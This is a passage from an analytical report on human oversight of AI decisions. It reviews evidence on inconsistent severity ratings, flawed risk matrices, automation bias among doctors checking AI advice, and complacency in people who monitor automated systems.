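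Even the size of the list is open to interpretation. Cornu and colleagues count 742 drug pairs, while *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* counts 360.

*Drug-drug interactions that should be noninterruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue* (Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues, 2013) reports that a second panel identified 33 interactions that do not justify interrupting a doctor. These made up 36% of the interactions displayed at one institution. Three of the five systems showed no interruptive alerts for any of the 33. In Brussels, these interactions could have generated 53,437 alerts during the study but generated none.

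DelphiCare sometimes gave the same level to combinations from the two lists, although the lists mark the extremes and a grading scheme should be able to tell them apart. It rated both tricyclic antidepressants with MAO inhibitors, from the high-priority list, and thyroid hormones with calcium salts, from the low-priority list, at level 3.

Harm is hard to rate consistently partly because people use severity labels differently. In *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) found no consensus on how many levels of severity there should be or what to call them. The US Veterans Administration used "critical" and "significant", while the vendor First DataBank used "contraindicated", "severe" and "moderate". The experts they consulted thought likelihood mattered as much as severity but was harder to judge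 without knowing the patient. One argued that an interaction should count as more severe when doctors have an easy alternative, because there is less reason to accept the risk.

Raters are also influenced by how a rating will be used. PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (2014) attributes slow progress on better alerts partly to worries about liability if hospitals deploy warnings incorrectly. A vendor that fears being sued for a missing warning has a reason to rate harm too high, while a hospital whose staff are tired of warnings has a reason to rate it too low.

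Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015) report in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels* that an expert panel at a medical centre reviewed the 201 most frequent drug interaction alerts. To reduce the number that led to no action, the panel lowered the severity of 99. Overrides then fell by 6%, and those that pharmacists marked "not clinically significant" fell by 22%. Reported medication errors did not change significantly, which suggests that many of the original grades were too high. However, the follow-up lasted one month, too short to detect an increase in rare, severe errors.

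Structured discussion can help raters agree. In *Clinically Relevant Interactions with Anti-Infectives on Intensive Care Units*, seven senior hospital pharmacists in Germany judged 88 drug interactions by the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see the group's answers and then answer again. They reached consensus on 59% in the first round and 93% by the end of the second. The group was small and from one profession, and its agreement does not prove that its ratings were right. Still, the result suggests that some disagreement comes from haste or misunderstanding, which an organisation can reduce.

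### When a matrix ranks risks backwards

Even if everyone agreed on the probability and severity of each harm, sorting harms into the cells of a risk matrix could rank them in the wrong order. In 2008, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. A matrix can also give the same rating to very different risks.

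To see how a ranking can go wrong, suppose a company calls the yearly probability of a harmful failure "high" if it is above 50%, and the severity "high" if it is above $50,000. It rates a system as high-risk if both are high, medium-risk if only one is, and low-risk if neither is.

| System | Probability | Severity | Rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | $10,000 | Medium | $6,500 |
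| B | 37.5% | $37,500 | Low | $14,063 |
| C | 10% | $65,000 | Medium | $6,500 |

System B has more than twice the expected harm of either of the others, but it gets the lowest rating and so the least oversight. The three were chosen so that the probability (in percent) and the severity (in thousands of dollars) add up to 75. Among all systems with that sum, those rated low have an expected harm of at least $12,500, and those rated medium have less. The matrix therefore ranks every pair of low and medium systems in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

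This extreme result occurs only when probability falls as severity rises. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that wrong rankings are less likely but still possible when the two are unrelated. For AI, more severe harms could plausibly be less probable if developers test most thoroughly where mistakes would be worst.

In this argument, Cox treats risk as probability multiplied by severity. A company that is especially afraid of large losses might deliberately rank C above B. But that preference can't justify ranking A above B, because A's failures are the mildest of the three.

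People usually defend matrices by saying that a rough ranking is better than none. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, take Cox's critique seriously but accept that a matrix can help people discuss risks and distinguish high ones from low ones. The earlier example of a reviewer with 960 cases supports this, because sorting helped once the riskiest tenth contained more than about 15% of the errors. Real systems also vary far more than A, B and C, and almost any matrix would separate software that plans radiotherapy from software that recommends shoes.

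The defence is weaker for systems near a boundary, where a small change in an estimate moves the system to another tier. It is also weaker when an organisation has numerical estimates, because it could multiply them instead of using the matrix.

### Do people agree about AI risk?

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies in which experts rated AI output for both the severity and the likelihood of potential harm. After 90 minutes of joint training, three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health, rating each from 1 to 5 on these two factors and six others.

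The psychiatrists agreed poorly on both severity and likelihood. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It was 0.19 for severity and 0.16 for likelihood, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. The two scores also had a correlation of 0.91, so the psychiatrists were in effect rating overall risk twice, and a matrix filled in with these scores would hold only about as much information as a single rating.

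Across all eight factors, the psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on ADHD. Interviews suggested that they had different priorities. One asked first whether a response could hurt someone, while another worried that a safe but cold response would make the person close the chat and not try again. More training might not resolve this difference.

The low correlations probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. One psychiatrist's severity scores averaged 4.73 out of 5, which leaves little room to distinguish responses, and this statistic falls when the rated items are similar. Three raters is also a small sample. An organisation comparing a chatbot with a spam filter would surely find more agreement than one comparing 360 chatbot responses.

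Other studies found better agreement on easier or narrower tasks. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors used a written rubric to score the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of 30 cases and were within one level in 96.7%. A one-level difference may matter little if the score feeds into a larger calculation, but it can decide whether anyone reviews the system if a tier begins at a particular level. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four raters sorted the requirements of the EU AI Act into three categories. Agreement was 0.69 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was lowest (0.61) for the category that required judging risks specific to AI.

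High agreement can also hide a shared mistake. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) had three AI models grade the severity of actions by AI agents, and their agreement was 0.91 on a similar scale. But all three gave level 4 to every sequence of actions that belonged at level 6, because they graded the worst single action and did not account for a later step that made it worse.

Experts still disagree widely about the largest harms, even after repeated discussion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks to society over three Delphi rounds. The experts typically rated severity as "substantial", but they disagreed sharply on the probability of a catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record. The scale also illustrates Cox's point about different risks sharing a rating, because "substantial"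 covered up to 99 casualties and the next level, "severe", went up to a million deaths.

The EU AI Act avoids some of these problems by listing many high-risk uses in advance, but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the assessment to providers and deployers. In *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner watched or surveyed 78 employees of a large company as they classified AI systems under the Act with an online tool. The employees struggled with the legal definitions and with what the Act covers, and clear explanations and worked examples helped.

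AI systems also change in ways that drugs do not. The chemistry of simvastatin and ketoconazole stayed the same while their grade changed, but a software update or a new use can suddenly alter an AI system's error rate. A model that drafts adverts may be low-risk until someone uses it to draft instructions for patients leaving hospital. Jafari and colleagues found that the amount of disagreement between raters varied by AI model, so a rating process that was reliable for a company's old model may not be reliable for its new one. Risk scores produced by software can also shift between versions, which matters most when a low score means less human review.

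The probability of harm should be easier to rate for AI than for drug interactions. A company can run each new version of a system on thousands of past cases with known answers and count the errors before anyone relies on it, whereas a hospital can't give patients a dangerous pair of drugs to see how often they come to harm. If the test cases resemble real ones, these tests could give the probability axis a firmer basis than DelphiCare's four categories, though severity would still be a matter of judgement.

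Having two people rate each system separately would at least show an organisation which ratings are in doubt. The cautious response is to put disputed systems in the stricter tier. But if most of them are safe, reviewers in that tier will see errors in a smaller share of the cases they check, which may make them less likely to notice them.

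## Do people who approve each decision notice wrong advice?

Even if an organisation rates harm well and has a person approve its riskiest decisions, that person still has to recognise bad advice. Researchers test this by giving people some wrong advice and counting how often they correct it. Many of these experiments use doctors, who should be better at this than most approvers because they have trained for years to make the judgements they are checking.

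### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The radiologists gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that runs from clearly benign to probably malignant and helps doctors decide what to do next.

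The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the suggestions for the next 40 mammograms, 12 (30%) were wrong.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct rating when the suggestion was correct | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
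| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. They still got only 45.5% of cases right when the suggestion was wrong, though this is a rough estimate because there were five of them.

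The last column roughly shows how often the radiologists noticed wrong advice. It's probably an underestimate, because a radiologist who rejected the suggested category but chose a different wrong one would count as incorrect.

The radiologists also gave a different rating in about 18% to 20% of the cases where the suggestion was correct. In the expected-value model, this is *w*, the share of correct decisions that a reviewer overturns. If we ignore the reviewer's time and treat all errors as equally harmful, review helps only if p·d is greater than (1 − p)·w. At each group's rates, the software would have to be wrong in more than 28% of cases for the very experienced group's review to help, and in about half of cases for the inexperienced group's.

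Those thresholds are only illustrative. A missed cancer does much more harm than a disagreement between two benign categories, and both rates would probably change if the software were wrong less often.

When the system suggested too high a category, inexperienced radiologists followed it more than the others. Their average bias score was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. Some of this difference may be caution, because an unsure junior doctor has good reason to prefer a false alarm to a missed cancer.

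In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the readings had no clinical consequences and that the 30% error rate is far above that of systems in clinical use. Radiologists might try harder, and catch more errors, if a patient's health depended on the reading. But frequent errors give people more reason to be suspicious, so radiologists using a system that is wrong once in 200 cases might catch a smaller share of its mistakes.

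The experiment also did not compare these results with radiologists reading without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging noted. It therefore cannot show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged on their own.

### Commission and omission errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A *commission error* is following wrong advice, and an *omission error* is missing a problem because the software did not flag it.

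An experiment on brain scans measured commission errors and, unlike the mammography experiment, included an unaided comparison. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in 20 cases, reading each case both with and without AI. Some of the AI's findings were false alarms.

Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the false-alarm cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23.3% with it. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones. Each figure comes from only 30 readings, so the very experienced readers may be more susceptible than they appear. The task may also have suited them, because the AI marked a particular spot that they could inspect, whereas a BI-RADS suggestion is a judgement about the whole image.

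Taib and colleagues (2026) studied omission errors by tracking the eyes of breast-screening readers. According to Sánchez, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reported that the readers also fixated less often and for less time in these cases. At least some of the time, they seem not to have examined the cancer properly, which makes it less likely that they saw it, weighed it up and deferred to the software. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included more errors than readers would meet in practice.

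An organisation that tests its reviewers without the software could therefore badly overestimate how often they catch wrong advice. A hospital that tested these readers unaided would record 71%, but the relevant figure for oversight is 39%.

Omission errors are also harder to prevent through procedures. An organisation can require a signature on every recommendation, but when a warning is missing, the approver has nothing specific to check. The approver has to search the whole case, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

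### Doctors approving text from language models

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 messages from fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained errors. The doctors could edit each draft before sending it, so the experiment directly tested human-in-the-loop approval.

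The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts without any edits, according to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service. Others edited a draft but left the error in place or only partly fixed it. In all, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal with an error adequately, which implies a catch rate of about 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reported that all but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

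In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial testing whether doctors with training in AI would do better. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half of them the original recommendations and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three of the six.

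Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

The effect of each wrong recommendation was probably larger than these averages. If the scores cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores in those three fell by about 28 points on average. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some doctors may never have seen the errors. Participants also had over 12 minutes per case, which is more than many approvers get. The course did not prevent the problem, but the trial can't show whether it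 helped, because every participant had taken it.

### The mistakes doctors would have made anyway

A doctor who gives the same wrong answer as an AI may not have followed it, because some cases mislead both. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, classifies a trainee's answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. This definition includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

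In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) dealt with this by running the AI in the background even when doctors could not see its suggestions. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose conditions were deliberately hard to diagnose. The researchers randomly assigned each consultation to show or hide the AI's suggestions. The errors were the AI's own rather than planted. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the tool, among the authors' affiliations.

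When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56.9% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 40.4% where it was hidden. Much of the agreement therefore came from doctors making the same mistake as the AI independently. The adjusted difference was 17.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the result suggests overreliance but is not firm evidence of it.

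The published counts also let us compare how doctors responded to good and bad suggestions. The table shows how often the doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's main suggestion.

| AI's suggestion | Hidden from the doctor | Visible to the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

Seeing an AI suggestion moved doctors towards it by about 18 points when it was right and 16 points when it was wrong. If the doctors had been good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, the first number would have been much larger. The numbers are small, but they are consistent with doctors giving the AI's opinion some extra weight without being able to tell when it deserved it.

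In the 51 consultations where the visible suggestion was wrong, doctors put a different diagnosis first in 22 (43%), but the counts imply that this diagnosis was correct in only about six of the 51 (12%). When the suggestion was hidden, doctors were right in about 14 of 47 consultations (30%). Approvers who reject bad advice must still find the right answer, and in hard cases that may be more difficult than rejecting the advice.

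The way software presents its advice may also affect whether people notice that it is wrong. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases. The radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis from GPT-4 25% to 31% of the time when it was given alone without reasoning, and 63% to 80% of the time when it was at the top of a ranked list of five.

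GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so some of this gap may come from the cases rather than the presentation. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth possibility. If so, giving approvers more options could make them less likely to notice that every option is wrong. This could happen in any field where software drafts options for a person to approve. More evidence about how to keep overseers attentive is needed to judge whether detailed explanations are a good remedy.

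### Advice that is hard to check

People are more likely to defer to software when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026). The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often. These findings may share a cause, since novices find the same output harder to verify.

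Sánchez offers a similar explanation for why AI has helped more with detecting growths in images than with open-ended diagnosis. If software draws a box around a possible growth, a doctor can check it by looking inside the box. But if the software suggests that a patient's fatigue, rash and joint pain come from a rare autoimmune disease, checking that takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis from scratch. Sánchez acknowledges that no trial has tested this explanation directly.

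Under Lijo's search formula, if the average time needed to find an error rises from five minutes to 20, the chance that a five-minute check finds it falls from 63% to 22%, even though the person is just as diligent. The chance falls further if people also give up sooner on checks that seem unlikely to succeed.

This is a problem for tiered oversight, because serious decisions are often complicated. A person can tell at a glance that a shop has recommended the wrong shoes, but may need an hour with a patient's records to find out that a cancer treatment is unsuitable. Organisations are most likely to require approval for decisions like the cancer treatment. The matrix of probability and severity leaves out how long a competent person would need to find an error, although that may determine whether requiring approval is useful.

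Missing information can also make wrong advice hard to notice. In the experiment on patient messages, a doctor could compare the draft with the message. But a doctor approving a treatment plan may need test results that are on another system. An approver who cannot see the evidence can only judge whether the recommendation sounds plausible, and language models are particularly good at writing plausible text.

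### Does assistance still improve decisions overall?

Experiments with planted errors measure what happens when advice is bad, but most advice is good. In a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that Liu and colleagues cite, correct AI support raised the chance of an accurate decision by a factor of ten (presumably in odds), while incorrect support lowered accuracy to well below what people achieved alone. The net effect depends on how often the support is correct.

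The net effect of AI advice is often positive, even when much of the advice is wrong. In Cusacovich and colleagues' trial, the doctor's top three diagnoses included a correct one in 62.3% of consultations without AI and 74.6% with it, after adjustment, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Yet the AI's main suggestion was wrong in more than a third of the assisted consultations. Consultations took 10.7% longer with AI.

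In the same trial, doctors gained most from AI in the hardest cases but did 7.7 points worse with it in the easiest quarter. This pattern may be partly an artefact of how the researchers defined difficulty, which was by how well doctors did without AI in the same experiment. A case in which the unaided doctors happened to be lucky would look easy, and AI would then appear to make doctors do worse on it.

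Other studies also found benefits, though they varied a great deal:

- In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 58 physicians, those who could use a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with conventional resources. They took about the same time per case.
- An earlier randomised trial of 50 physicians, which Sánchez reviews, found scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.
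- Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of a patient with chest pain. After seeing GPT-4's advice, their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the group that saw a white male patient, and from 63% to 80% in the group that saw a Black female patient. The randomisation was between patients, so all the physicians saw the advice, and some of the gain could have come from answering a second time.
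- Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 physicians a model's ten likeliest diagnoses for five cases each. Less experienced physicians improved until they were statistically indistinguishable from specialists, who did not improve significantly. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, physicians' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help.
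- In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients that Sánchez also reviews, software that flags growths in real time raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

These studies mostly compare doctors using AI with doctors working alone, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to give doctors AI. To judge human-in-the-loop oversight, an organisation also needs to compare the AI plus a human approver with the AI alone, and those results are less favourable to the approver. In the trial with 58 physicians, the language model alone outscored the physicians using it by 11.5 points. The model alone scored 92% in the earlier trial of 50, and AI alone outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and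 AI did no better than AI alone.

Approvers can therefore lower average accuracy by rejecting good advice as well as by accepting bad advice. But these experiments don't settle whether to remove approvers, because they mostly used written cases that contained the relevant facts. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient and notice something that nobody entered into the software. Average accuracy also gives harmless and fatal errors equal weight, so it understates the value of an approver who stops a lethal dose.

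The counts from the simulated consultations show that advice can improve doctors' diagnoses even when they rarely correct its mistakes. Seeing a correct suggestion raised the doctors' chance of a correct first diagnosis by about 18 percentage points, and seeing a wrong one lowered it by about the same amount. If those effects held for an AI that was wrong 10% of the time, doctors would make about 14 more correct diagnoses in every 100 cases than they would alone, but they would correct only about 12% of the AI's mistakes. A hospital with these results would be wrong to list the doctor as an effective safeguard, even though it could truthfully report that AI had improved its diagnoses.

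This matters more as models improve. The experiments mostly used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so their advice should be more useful, but approvers may also check it less.

Long use may also weaken the skills approvers need. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. Before their centres introduced AI detection software, they found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall. If their skills did decline, they became worse at finding the adenomas that the software misses.

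### Do doctors check more when the stakes are higher?

Tiered oversight depends on approvers being at least as careful with dangerous decisions as with trivial ones. The experiments described here measured how often doctors accepted wrong advice, but none tested whether doctors were more careful when the stakes were higher by comparing otherwise similar errors that would do different amounts of harm. Spitzer and colleagues say they did not assess the potential harm from incorrect decisions.

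The experiment on patient messages offers weak evidence that doctors don't pay much more attention to severe errors. Medical Economics reported that some of the errors in the drafts had serious safety implications, yet for each error, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal with it adequately. If severity strongly increased attention, that number might have varied more. But there were only four errors, and they also differed in how easy they were to spot.

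Doctors in a simulation also know that no patient will suffer, so the results could underestimate how carefully they check in a real clinic. But real clinics have interruptions and queues, and the software is usually right, all of which could make doctors check less carefully. A better experiment would give doctors the same wrong recommendation in cases that differ only in how much harm it would cause. For instance, kidney disease could make the same excessive dose unpleasant for one patient and fatal for another. If doctors caught the error no more often in the fatal case, assigning approval by severity would have a person review the worst errors without making that person any more likely to catch them.

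## Can a person who only monitors catch rare failures?

An approver has to answer every recommendation, but under human-over-the-loop oversight the AI keeps acting unless the monitor steps in, so on most days the monitor only watches. Psychologists studied this kind of monitoring in process plants and cockpits long before anyone proposed it for AI.

### The job that automation leaves behind

The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Bainbridge (1983). Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see operators as unreliable, automate whatever they can, and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including watching the automation for faults. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it.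 An alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, and someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

Four years later, an airliner crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, attributes the accident partly to complacent reliance on automation. The crew had not used the checklist that would have shown them that the wing flaps and slats were not extended. The warning system was not working, so they heard no warning, just as they would have heard none on a correctly prepared aircraft.

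One traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them write down readings at intervals. Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as an approver can sign a form without reading it.

A monitor who notices a fault must then take over, and Bainbridge argues that automation erodes the skills this requires. An experienced plant operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, but after months of only watching may overshoot and correct repeatedly, like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use, and new staff who have never run the plant by hand may not acquire it at all. Bainbridge was concerned that the automated plants of 1983 depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have.

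Someone who is only monitoring also lacks an up-to-date picture of what is happening. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who suddenly has to take over gets no such preparation, and the process is probably behaving strangely at the time.

These effects multiply. In the earlier example, a reviewer who noticed 80% of errors and correctly resolved 75% of those had a catch rate of 60%. If long periods of watching halved both percentages, the catch rate would fall to 15%.

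Bainbridge also questions whether a person can check a computer that is faster and uses more information. At best, the monitor can judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable. But if the organisation installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why human judgement should determine whether those decisions are accepted. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge recommends a reliable automatic response, or not building the process if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. That is stricter than Singapore's advice on safety-critical systems.

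### The flight-simulation experiments

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, and early laboratory experiments did not clearly demonstrate complacency. Prinzel describes an experiment by Thackray and Touchstone (1989) in which people performed a simulated air traffic control task, some with an automated aid to help prevent collisions. The aid failed twice in two hours. Participants were slower to respond to the first failure but faster to respond to the second. This is only partly reassuring, because in a job where a serious failure happens once in several years, nearly every failure would be like the first one in the experiment.

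Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, suspected that complacency develops when people have other work to do. In two experiments, they had 40 people use a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. Participants kept a marker on target and managed fuel by hand. Automation watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any it missed.

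According to Prinzel, the automation dealt with a constant 87.5% of malfunctions for some participants and a constant 56.25% for others. For the rest, it alternated between these two reliability levels every ten minutes.

| Automation's reliability | Malfunctions left to the person, out of every 16 | Share of those the person detected |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 2 | About a third, averaged over both constant conditions |
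| Constant, low | 7 | (as above) |
| Alternating | 2 or 7 | About four fifths |

The difference between constant and alternating reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. A later experiment by the same three researchers repeated the comparison with the automated gauges in the centre of the screen. People still monitored poorly when reliability was constant, so the gauges' position at the edge of the screen was not the main cause. (Whether organisations could use varying reliability as a remedy is a separate question.)

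When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people did about equally badly whether it missed one malfunction in eight or nearly half of them. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability. But Schuler combined results from many experiments and found that people cross-checked automation more when it performed worse. The 1993 experiments divided 40 people among several groups, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference between high and low reliability. Schuler's analysis is better evidence on the effect of reliability, but the 1993 result suggests that people can also grow complacent with a poor system if it is consistently poor.

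Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They could see the failures and knew how to respond, so the poor results when people had three tasks came from competition for their attention.

The same person with the same screen can therefore be a good or bad monitor depending on what else they have to do. Organisations often automate a task to free people for other work, and they save little labour if the monitor can do nothing else. But giving the monitor other duties creates conditions like those in which people missed about two thirds of the failures.

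The single-task result may be consistent with Bainbridge's half-hour limit, because the sessions lasted only half an hour and failures were frequent. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested more realistic monitoring by having the automation fail only once. When people had all three flight tasks to do, fewer detected the failure in the last ten minutes of a 30-minute session than in the first ten. The same happened when people did only a simple watching task. People who monitored only the flight simulation's more complex display did equally well early and late. Dull displays and competing tasks therefore both seem to be risks, while someone who only monitors an interesting display may do fine, at least for half an hour.

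### What attention explains

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and gave attention the central role in complacency. In their account, a person with several tasks shifts attention away from the one that the automation seems to be handling. The person may look at the gauge for that task less often, or look at it without taking in what it shows. They extend this account to automation bias, which they see as overlapping with complacency. This fits the breast-screening result, in which readers fixated less on cancers that AI had not marked.

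According to the review, both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and training, instructions and working in a team do not prevent automation bias. This is a problem for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which relies on overseers remaining aware of automation bias.

Aviation records support the idea that other work draws attention away. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reviews an analysis of 143 incidents that aviation staff reported between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the main reason people lost track of the situation, and distraction by another task was the most common cause of that failure. Gawron gives the example of the 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami, in which the crew were trying to sort out a landing-gear light while the aircraft slowly descended. Incident reports can't show how often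 distracted crews noticed a problem in time, because those flights produce fewer reports.

People also differ in how well they monitor automation. In an experiment with 40 undergraduates that Gawron describes, those who scored high on a questionnaire about reliance on automation were worse at monitoring an automated system. They were also worse at a manual tracking task, so something more general than trust in machines may explain part of the result. In another experiment, a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout a period when it was failing.

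Prinzel found that people who were confident of their monitoring ability were less prone to complacency but managed their workload less well, so confidence has both advantages and drawbacks as a criterion for selecting monitors.

### More automation, better routine work, worse recovery

If people monitor poorly because the automation has taken over too much, giving them a larger part in the work should help them when the automation fails. More automation improves performance while it works but makes people worse at recovering when it doesn't. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall harder. The claim rests on a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, most of them with students.

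The meta-analysis ranked each experiment's conditions by how much the automation did, then correlated those ranks with several outcomes. A correlation of +1 means an outcome always rose with more automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | −0.34 |
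| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | −0.24 |

The evidence is thinner for failures than for routine work. Only nine of the experiments measured how people performed after taking over, and several of those found no effect. The method also gave large and small significant differences the same weight, so the correlations do not measure how much worse people performed.

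Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the very few experiments that tested this move, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after failure was −0.90. An AI system that recommends an action for a person to approve is already choosing the action, even though the person is in the loop. A person who only watches the AI carry out its choice does even less of the work.

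The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) had already made a similar distinction for US air traffic control. It lists detecting unexpected, infrequent events among controllers' weaknesses, and solving new problems with good information among their strengths. It recommends automating decisions less where uncertainty and risk are higher. For example, software might hand an aircraft over to another controller, but clearing a pilot to change course is riskier because the pilot may misunderstand or be unable to comply. This also matches human involvement to risk, but the controller still chooses the action, whereas tiered oversight often has a person check a choice made by software.

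Critics doubt that the lumberjack effect applies to experts doing realistic work. Jamieson and Skraaning tested it with professional operators in a full-scale control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). In an earlier exchange with another researcher, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so researchers cannot safely predict performance in a power station from small laboratory tasks.

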